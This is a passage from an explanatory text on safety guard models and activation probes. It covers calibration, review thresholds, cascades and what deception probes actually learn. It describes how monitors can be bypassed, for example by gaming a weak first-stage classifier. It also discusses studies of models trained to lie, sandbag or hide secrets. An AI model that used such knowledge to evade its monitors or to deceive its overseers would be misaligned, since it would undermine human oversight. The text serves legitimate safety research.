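Platt scaling keeps the scores in order as long as a is positive, so it cannot change the AUROC, as *CaliPPer* (2026) points out. But it can change labels at a threshold of 0.5, because b moves the point at which the new score reaches 0.5.

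The method works well only if an S-shaped curve fits the data. For the hypothetical detector used earlier to compare thresholds, the fit is exact, with a = 2 and b = −2 when half of the inputs are harmful.

Isotonic regression makes the weaker assumption that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out examples by score and calculates the share of positives at each score level. If a level has a smaller share than the one below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises. The table shows the result for 50 invented requests.

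| Original score | Unsafe requests | Share unsafe | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.90 |

The second and third levels are in the wrong order, so the method combines them into one level with 6 unsafe requests out of 20. The method never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, which may change the AUROC slightly and make it impossible to set a strict threshold precisely.

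Isotonic regression can follow a curve that Platt scaling would miss if it has enough data, but with little data it fits random variation in the sample. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) found signs of this in medical data. The study measured the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and lower for a model whose probabilities are too extreme. Slopes ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 after Platt scaling and from 0.51 to 0.83 after isotonic regression. Temperature scaling gave inconsistent results, and the study notes that this method has no constant term to adjust.

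None of these methods can recover information that the scores lack. The probes in the medical study were trained on textbook-style questions, and their AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when the same questions appeared in three other styles. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling would not change that loss.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration requires no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and reads the probabilities of the two labels. Any preference for one label must then come from the guard or its instructions. The developer divides each label's probability on a real request by its probability on the empty input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

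In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard assigned a probability of 0.755 to "safe" and 0.245 to "unsafe" when the input was a single space. Suppose it assigns a real request 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe". Dividing each probability by the corresponding one for the space gives 0.79 and 1.63. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.33 and 0.67, so the label changes from "safe" to "unsafe". With two labels, the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the same number for every request, here about 3.1, so the order of the scores stays the same.

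Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration was the most effective method for prompts, except with WildGuard. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the benchmarks may explain some of this. Two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so any method that raises every "unsafe" score will tend to reduce the ECE on them. For Llama Guard 2, contextual calibration reduced the average ECE from 22.9% to 20.0%. The ECE fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's prompts, 31% of which are harmful.

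WildGuard is an extreme case. When given a single space as input, it assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on the two harmful sets, but its average ECE over all seven sets rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. An empty message is arguably safe, so a strong preference for "safe" may be a reasonable answer rather than a bias to remove.

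Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the guard's average probabilities over many unlabelled inputs. This works poorly if most of those inputs belong to one category, because the method treats a correct preference for that category as bias. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.6% to 24.9%.

The next table compares the four main methods for a detector with two labels.

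| Method | Data needed | What it changes | Order of scores | Labels at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | How extreme scores are | Same | Same |
| Platt scaling | Labelled examples | Extremeness and lean toward one label | Same if a is positive | Can change |
| Isotonic regression | More labelled examples | Any rising curve | Never reversed, but ties can appear | Can change |
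| Contextual calibration | An input with no content | Lean toward one label | Same | Can change |

### Calibration during training

Pham and colleagues tried to train a guard to give more reliable confidence scores. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation or a record of an AI agent using tools. If a guard has high confidence about a case in one format but low confidence in another, its confidence in the first is probably too high.

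Their training penalty compares two numbers. The first, c, is the guard's confidence in its label for one version of a case. The second, r, is the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The penalty for each version is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Differences of up to 0.05 are not penalized. If c is 0.95 and r is 0.65, the difference exceeds 0.05 by 0.25, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125. Swapping the two values halves the penalty, because the researchers consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence.

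The resulting guard, UniGuard, had an average ECE of 7.9% on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, compared with about 30% for a version trained without the penalty. Temperature scaling gave an average of 18.5% and contextual calibration 15.3%. Thermometer, which predicts a suitable temperature for the task, came closest to UniGuard, at about 10%. F1 was similar in all these versions.

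The number r comes from the same guard, not from observed frequencies, so a guard that is equally overconfident in every format may receive little or no penalty. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's average ECE was almost the same as that of the Qwen3Guard model it started from. Calibration improved in unfamiliar formats, and the researchers also found that a confidence threshold carried over to them better.

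### Correcting for a new base rate

When the base rate changes, scores are no longer calibrated, as happened with Perspective's toxicity scores. Bayes' rule gives a simple correction if the new base rate is known.

A score changes the odds in the same way as the sleeper-agent probe's flag did. It multiplies the prior odds, which are b / (1 − b) at a base rate of b, by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among positives than among negatives:

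odds given the score = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is the same in the old and new populations, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In balanced data, half of the inputs are positive, so the prior odds are 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 from such data corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the base rate is instead 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1/999 and the corrected odds are 9 × 1/999 = 9/999. This is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. The table gives the same correction for other scores and base rates.

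| Score on balanced data | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Many guards are tested on sets in which a third or more of the examples are harmful, and their scores would need a large correction in ordinary traffic. LLaDA-Guard converts its score to a probability on the explicit assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. The score estimates the log-likelihood ratio, so a developer can adjust for a different base rate by adding the log prior odds before applying the sigmoid.

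In Platt scaling, correcting for the base rate changes only b. For the hypothetical detector, a base rate of 1 in 100 lowers b from −2 to about −6.6, while a stays at 2. *PROBE* (2026), a system for searching databases with a language model, uses the same idea as an approximation when it fits its scores to samples with different shares of positives.

The correction keeps the scores in the same order, but it can change many labels. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate, which may be hard to get when positives are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000, the balanced score of 0.9 becomes 1.8%, twice the previous figure.

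The assumption about the likelihood ratio is just as important. It holds if only the proportions of positives and negatives change, and the kinds of inputs within each group stay the same. Test sets often break it on purpose. XSTest, for example, includes safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and ordinary users write fewer of those.

Suppose that 9% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless prompts in a balanced test set score about 0.9. That score is calibrated on the test set, because 9 in 10 of the prompts that get it are harmful. In real traffic, 9% of harmful prompts still get that score, but the harmless prompts are less tricky and only 0.1% of them do. If 1 in 1,000 real prompts is harmful, about 90 harmful and 999 harmless prompts in a million score about 0.9. The true probability that one of these prompts is harmful is about 8.3%, but correcting the score only for the base rate would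 give 0.9%. If real harmless prompts were trickier than those in the test set, the same correction would give a probability that was too high.

### Calibrated for whom

A score is calibrated only for a particular population, and it may not be calibrated for each group within it. For example, 80 English requests and 20 Hindi requests might all score 0.8. If 72 of the English requests and 8 of the Hindi ones are unsafe, the score is calibrated for the whole set. But 90% of the English requests are unsafe and only 40% of the Hindi ones are, so a moderator who reads only Hindi requests would find half as many unsafe ones as expected from the score.

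Liu and colleagues found that a guard's calibration varied with the model whose responses it was checking. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala. Each group had only about 60 responses, so chance may account for some of the difference, but a developer who replaces the model behind a chatbot would be wise to check the guard's calibration again.

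Calibration also depends on the labels used to measure it, including any mistakes in them. A company might count questions about lethal doses of medicine as unsafe and find that 80 of the 100 requests scoring 0.8 are unsafe. Another company that allows such questions might count only 50 of the same 100 requests as unsafe. The score of 0.8 is calibrated for the first company but much too high for the second.

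## Decisions that leave room for doubt

If a calibrated detector gives a request a score of 0.5, "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely to be wrong, but a single threshold assigns one of them anyway. A developer can instead let the detector label only the clearer cases and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

### Two thresholds

A detector abstains when it gives an input no label. The usual design has two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, refuses those that reach the upper one, and sends everything in between to review. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector labels, and selective error is the share of those labels that are wrong. The table shows 1,000 invented requests.

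| Score | Requests | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| 0.8 or more | 100 | 92 | 8 |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 50 unsafe requests and flags 36 safe ones, an error rate of 8.6%. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, it labels 800 requests and gets 22 wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective error is 2.75%.

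The other 200 requests still need an answer. The single threshold got 64 of them wrong, so review helps only if the reviewers make fewer than 64 mistakes. If they are wrong 15% of the time, they add 30 errors to the detector's 22, and the whole system's error rate is 5.2%.

If the scores are probabilities, the width of the band follows from the same costs as a single threshold, plus the cost of a review, c_R. Suppose that reviewers are always right. Review is then the cheapest choice when c_R is less than both the expected cost of flagging, (1 − p) × c_FP, and that of letting the request through, p × c_FN. This is the case when

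c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, the review band runs from 0.01 to 0.8. It is lopsided because misses are so bad that even a 2% risk justifies a review. If a review is as bad as a false alarm, the band disappears.

### High F1 on easy cases

A detector can appear to improve just by labelling fewer inputs. For the 1,000 invented requests, F1 is 0.77 when the detector labels all of them with the single threshold and 0.89 when it labels only the 800 outside the band. If it labelled only the 100 with the highest scores, F1 would be 0.96 at 10% coverage.

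Pham and colleagues found the same effect when they compared UniGuard with a version trained without its calibration penalty. For each version, they chose the confidence threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation data while accepting at least 80% of cases. They then applied that threshold to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. Any case below it would go to a person or a stronger model.

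| Benchmark | Version | F1, all cases | F1, accepted cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Without penalty | 66.0% | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| ATBench | UniGuard | 66.4% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| PolicyGuardBench | Without penalty | 66.8% | 79.9% | 41.9% |
| PolicyGuardBench | UniGuard | 64.8% | 67.2% | 78.4% |
| DynaBench | Without penalty | 74.8% | 85.4% | 40.7% |
| DynaBench | UniGuard | 74.9% | 82.3% | 75.9% |

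The version without the penalty does much better only on the cases it accepts, because it accepts fewer and easier ones. On ATBench, a set of records of AI agents using tools, it would have sent 66% of cases to review, though its developer had planned for at most 20%.

The test shows that UniGuard's threshold carried over better. Showing that its confidence also separates right labels from wrong ones better would require comparing the two versions at the same coverage. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard set aside about 22% of cases and gained only 2 points of F1, so it must have accepted many of the cases it labeled wrongly.

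### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the band with a statistical guarantee. For each input, it produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The developer takes n labelled examples not used in training and, for each one, calculates 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake gets a value near 1. The developer then sorts these values from lowest to highest and finds q, the value whose position is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, where α is the acceptable error rate. The prediction set for a new input contains every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

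With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, the position is 90. Suppose the 90th value is 0.7. A label then enters the set if its probability is at least 0.3. A request that scores 0.9 for "unsafe" gets the set {unsafe}, one that scores 0.1 gets {safe}, and one that scores 0.6 gets {safe, unsafe} and can go to review. With two labels, the method therefore amounts to a review band, here from 0.3 to 0.7. If the 90th value is below 0.5, some requests get an empty set, and these can go to review too.

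The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

Statisticians call this coverage too, although it is not the share of inputs that the detector labels. This coverage depends on exchangeability, meaning that the 99 examples and the new input are equally likely to have come in any order. The new input's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The scores need not be calibrated for this to hold, but poor scores lead to a higher q and more sets that contain both labels.

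Exchangeability fails if the new requests have a different format or base rate, or if users reword their requests after a refusal. Even when it holds, the 90% is an average over all inputs. If 60 of 100 requests get both labels, those sets cannot be wrong, but all 10 permitted errors may be among the other 40, making 25% of the single labels wrong. If only 1% of requests are unsafe, the sets could omit "unsafe" for all the unsafe requests and still be right 99% of the time. To prevent such omissions, a developer can calculate a separate q for each label from examples with that label, which requires enough unsafe examples.

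The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. With 99 examples, the true figure for a particular q is usually between about 84% and 95%. A related method, Learn-then-Test, limits the chance of drawing a set that leads to a bad threshold. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a monitor in which a probe passes some conversations to a larger language model. The goal was an accuracy of at least 80%, with at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that fell short. Over 500 random splits of the data, the method chose a threshold that fell short 5.6% of the time, compared with 43.6% for simply accepting thresholds that reached 80% on the calibration data.

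In 34% of the trials, the method found no threshold that met the guarantee. When it did find one, the larger model had to read 45.2% of conversations on average, compared with 20.8% under the simpler rule. The method also assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one population, which is true of random splits of the same data but may not be true of live traffic.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector scores every input, and its score determines which inputs a more expensive detector examines. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the average cost per input as

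cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless inputs that go on to the second stage. They leave out harmful inputs because these are a negligible part of real traffic.

The formula explains the compute savings in a later system from the same company, Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to stop the language model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one cascade, a small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one behind it and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations,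 which uses almost no extra compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported saving.

For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines the logits from both stages:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, or scores of 0.88 and 0.05. The final logit is −0.25, or a score of 0.44, so the classifier lowers the probe's score without replacing it. The researchers combined the probe and the classifier because the two had less correlated scores than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that they tend to make different mistakes.

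The probe cannot refuse a query by itself, so its false alarms use computing time but do not block users. The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly 1 in 110 of those the probe flagged and passed on. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, the refusal rate would have been about 5.5%.

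Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%. But in the paper's tests, its own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less, 0.036%, but used about eight times as much compute.

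Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their Gemini probe two thresholds, so that it allowed or flagged the clear cases itself and passed the rest to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. Passing on more than the optimal share raised the error, which means Flash did worse than the probe on the additional prompts. These results are highly uncertain, and the error bars of most settings overlap.

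### Which cases to escalate

In the cascade that McKenzie and colleagues built for high-stakes conversations, a first detector scores a batch of conversations. The cascade sends a fixed number of them, those with scores closest to the middle of the batch, to a larger model and averages the two scores. Pona and colleagues object that a score in the middle suggests that the first detector may be wrong, but not that the larger model would do better.

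Pona and colleagues instead trained a second probe to predict how much the larger model would help. For an input with correct label y, they define the delegation value as

v = P_larger model(y) − P_probe(y)

The value v is the probability that the larger model gives to the correct label y, minus the probability that the safety probe gives to it. Because y is unknown when a new input arrives, the second probe has to estimate v from the activations.

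One example is a report on a wrist scan, whose correct label is "low-stakes". The safety probe correctly gave it a low score for "high-stakes", 0.051, but the larger model scored it almost 1, so v was about −0.95. Ranking by uncertainty sent the report to the larger model because 0.051 was fairly close to the middle of its batch. The second probe predicted a v of −0.66, so the report kept its original score. The reverse happened with a conversation in which a chatbot explained how to damage someone's car. The safety probe gave it a confident low-stakes score, so ranking by uncertainty did not send it to the larger model. The second probe did send it, and the larger model corrected the label.

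The new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than ranking by uncertainty when at most 35% of conversations could go to a strong second model. The gap was 6.6 points with a weak second model that did worse than the safety probe on average. With the weak model, the method sent on only about 35% of conversations even when allowed to send 80%.

The predictions were rough. Their rank correlation with the real delegation values was 0.33 for the strong model and 0.57 for the weak one. The researchers also trained the second probe on examples from the four test datasets, while the safety probe was trained only on synthetic conversations, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the test material. A developer who changed the second model would have to retrain the second probe.

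*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) describes a single probe that escalates by adding terms to its own score. It starts with an ordinary linear score, then adds terms for products of two activations, then three, up to five. After each step, it converts the total to a probability and stops if the result is outside a chosen band. In an illustration from the paper, a request for bomb-making instructions scores 0.47 after the linear step, 0.65 with pairs of activations and 0.80 with higher terms. With a band from 0.25 to 0.75, the probe would continue past the first two scores and stop at the last.

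Stopping early often gave about the same F1 as calculating every term, with little more computation than a linear probe. But even calculating every term raised F1 on test prompts by only 0.04 to 1.35 points over the linear probe across four language models. The method also stops immediately when the linear score is confidently wrong, so it would have missed the conversation about the car, as the uncertainty ranking did. Every term uses the same average of the prompt's activations, so the later terms cannot recover a short attack that the averaging has diluted.

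### Delay, workload and mistakes in the second stage

Only escalated inputs have to wait for a second stage. A second-stage model can usually finish its review while the user waits, but a human reviewer may take hours, and until then the system has to withhold the reply or release it unchecked.

A team could review by hand every exchange that Anthropic's full system would refuse, but not every exchange that the probe would flag. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would flag 55,000 and the full system would refuse 500. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the flagged exchanges would take about 458 hours, while reviewing the refusals would take about four.

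A second stage can correct false alarms from the first, but it never sees the harmful inputs that the first stage fails to flag. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful inputs and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that someone who learns to get a low score from a weaker first stage can avoid the stronger second stage altogether. In their tests, some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct flags. They caution that this advantage may not hold against people who deliberately look for inputs that the first stage misses.

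### A label between safe and unsafe

The same researchers suggest a first stage that sorts inputs into "harmless", "harmful" and "unsure". Some guard models already have a third label, but it may not mean "unsure". Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial", which suggests disagreement among people rather than uncertainty in the detector. Its strict mode counts such content as unsafe.

A middle label could cover several situations that call for different responses. If a message is in a language that the guard handles badly, the label records doubt and review makes sense, because a translation may show that the message is plainly safe. But reviewers disagree about where to draw the line on the request about cleaning products, so a second reviewer would only add another opinion. The operator could instead write a more precise rule, or choose a partial answer that explains which products to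 keep apart.

Disagreement may also come from different policies, as with the two companies' rules on lethal doses of medicine. Each policy gives a definite answer, so neither company needs a reviewer, and a setting such as strict mode can be enough. To find out which situation is most common, a developer could give reviewers more context for some of the middle cases and a single written policy for others, then see which change reduces disagreement.

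Comparisons between guards usually hide the middle label, "controversial". Pham and colleagues, for example, converted every guard's labels to "safe" or "unsafe" before calculating F1 and calibration error. Renormalising the probabilities over those two labels also hides it. A request with a probability of 0.90 for "controversial" and 0.05 for each of the other labels gets a score of 0.5, and so does one with 0.04 for "controversial" and 0.48 for each of the others. Only the first request has a label with high probability, but the two scores are the same.

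## What category a probe has learned

A guard model usually comes with a written policy that defines "unsafe", but a probe's category is defined only by its training examples, which researchers divide into positives and negatives. The probe can use any consistent difference between the two groups to separate them, so a "deception probe" may have learned a difference other than deception.

### How training examples define the category

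Suppose researchers collect lies that a model told because the prompt asked for them, and honest replies to prompts that asked for honesty. Suppose also that each reply has two activations. The first is 1 if the reply is a lie and 0 otherwise. The second is 3 if the prompt asks for a lie and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average honest reply, (0, 0), from the average lie, (1, 3), gives the probe the weights (1, 3). The honest replies then score 0 and the lies score 10, and the researchers put the threshold halfway between them, at 5.

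| Reply | Activations | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training positive: lies as instructed | (1, 3) | 10 | deceptive |
| Training negative: honest as instructed | (0, 0) | 0 | honest |
| New case: the prompt asks for a lie, but the reply is true | (0, 3) | 9 | deceptive |
| New case: lies without any instruction | (1, 0) | 1 | honest |

The probe labels every training example correctly and both new cases wrongly. It mostly detects the instruction, because the instruction changes the activations more than the lie does. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance what each activation represents, so they have to test the probe on cases that belong to one possible category but not another.

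### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Many deception probes have training data of this kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which the Apollo probe also follows.

Researchers insert a factual statement as the model's reply, once after a system prompt that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for dishonesty. They then train the probe to predict which prompt preceded the reply. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe cannot use the truth of the reply to tell the two cases apart.

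The model never chooses what to say in these examples, so the positive group need not contain a single lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that the real label is "the instruction was deceptive". If the two groups are the same size, the share of a model's own replies for which this label matches "the model lied" is

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of replies that are lies under each instruction. A model that lies in 2% of replies under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one gives (0.98 + 0.60) / 2, or 79%. A probe that perfectly detected the instruction would then be wrong about lying in 21% of cases.

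As a check, Jayabahu inserted replies that answered nothing, so that neither group contained a lie. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that these probes detect a deceptive prompt rather than a successful deception. Such probes could still help find models operating under deceptive instructions, including those whose replies happen to be correct.

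### When two categories share every label

Jayabahu studied the problem in a game where the truth is known. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, "the true bit" and "the answer the model should give" are the same in every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

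With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true bit has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who knew only the first figure might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model, until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have detected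 only a copy of it, which would not show what the model believed.

Testing on more conversations with allies would not reveal the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on different versions of the prompt both had perfect accuracy on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Truth, obedience and role

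A model can also give a false reply because it is playing a character who would say it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They ran eight probes from earlier work, plus an adapted version of one, on the replies.

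Most of the probes ranked true replies above false ones fairly well. But every true reply followed the assistant's system prompt and every false one followed a character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true and false replies after the character's prompt and tested the probes again.

A further test set truth against obedience to instructions. The model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The two possible replies were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means a probe usually ranked the false reply as more truthful.

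| What differed between the training groups | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive answer, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| A character's reason to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Reply that repeats or contradicts the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
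| True or false statement in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True or false statement, including cases where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The fourth kept its AUROC, probably because the examples in each training pair had the same system prompt and differed only in the reply. But in the obedience test, it scored the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of pairs.

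The last probe is the researchers' own. Its training data are much like those of the probe above it, but include one more topic and one more kind of example, in which the system prompt tells the model to answer falsely. Obeying that prompt means giving a false answer, so obedience no longer predicts the label. Both probes are linear classifiers that supposedly detect the same thing, but changing the training examples was enough to change the category learned.

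The perfect score is less surprising given that the researchers designed the training data with these tests in mind. They expect other confounds to remain, meaning differences that happen to go along with the intended one. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Something other than the three tested confounds must have caused that low score.

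In this study, von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. When the model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, that counts as a lie, even if the model has in some sense adopted the character's beliefs. They chose this definition because a falsehood can harm a user whatever the reason for it.

### Whether the model believes what it denies

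Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. In everyday usage, lying typically also requires an intention to deceive. Under the Institute's definition, a model that sincerely adopts a character's false belief is not lying, so the flat-earther's reply could get opposite labels in the two studies.

The definition makes reference labels hard to produce, because a model can give the same false answer whether or not it is lying. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce the sentence in response to certain questions, without any sense that the sentence is false.

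Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive or hide something. They found little evidence of the hidden belief in most families. The makers of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these teams, which had trained models to underperform on tests, wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

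The researchers who built other model families had tried to rule out simple memorisation. In one family, a model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. Cooney and colleagues reply that the model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret. They found the best evidence in a family of models trained to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it, because these models also applied the assumption when nobody asked about gender. But when the Institute tested an earlier model trained to treat users as women in new situations, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

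This was why the Institute trained its own models for the detector tests described earlier. It looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning and also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of new cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The tasks made gender relevant but did not require the model to use it, so even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%.

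Asking a model about itself is not a reliable alternative. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of the surveyed models, was asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. Its answers described these behaviours as its own on 17.5% to 20% of questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

Mistakes in the labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. One benchmark counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly in harmless settings but wrongly in a harmful one. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers, it disagreed with them in 34% of the cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If each disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would appear to catch 66% of lies and clear 87% of honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 76.5%.

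Verifying that a model is lying is circular, because researchers must detect that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. A test set verified this way leaves out lies that no current method can detect, and these may be the ones that matter most.

How serious this is depends on how the probe is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that a detector will be one useful signal among many, from a "strong hope", that it will support confident claims about beliefs. Detecting something that often accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, may be enough for the weak hope. A probe that mostly detects deceptive instructions could help an auditor decide which conversations to read.

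The strong hope involves claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". To support such a claim, a probe has to detect the belief itself, in models unlike any researchers have been able to verify. The Institute considers the strong hope far beyond what current methods can do and the weak hope plausible.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations. This category concerns the text, so labeling the conversations doesn't require verifying a belief, but somebody still has to decide which ones are high-stakes. As described earlier, GPT-4o rated the conversations, and the researchers discarded those in the middle of the scale.

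GPT-4o also wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It invented pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant illegally dumping waste near a coastal town and a school composting project that pupils had lost interest in, then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. In early versions, a single word was too often enough to identify the label, so the researchers used a classifier that only counts words to find and remove the worst examples. The words that best predicted high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", while "minor" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

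The probes then did well on six collections of other text, including medical reports and posts about mental health. The best had an average AUROC above 0.91, though at a false positive rate of 1% they caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the same collections, so the probes had learned more than a list of words. In a summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the new collections raised the AUROC to 0.94.

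Single words could still cause a probe to mislabel a prompt. The probe labelled a question about whether it had been wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed the label to low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed. The probe could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and it gave instructions for harassing people a lower score when they followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

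The researchers acknowledge that their probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes" rather than a broader concept. To check the labels, two of them rated each of 20 conversations from every collection. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6% of the time, even though GPT-4o had classed these conversations as clear-cut. The samples were small enough for chance to explain the difference between the two rates.

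### A probe that may have read one tag

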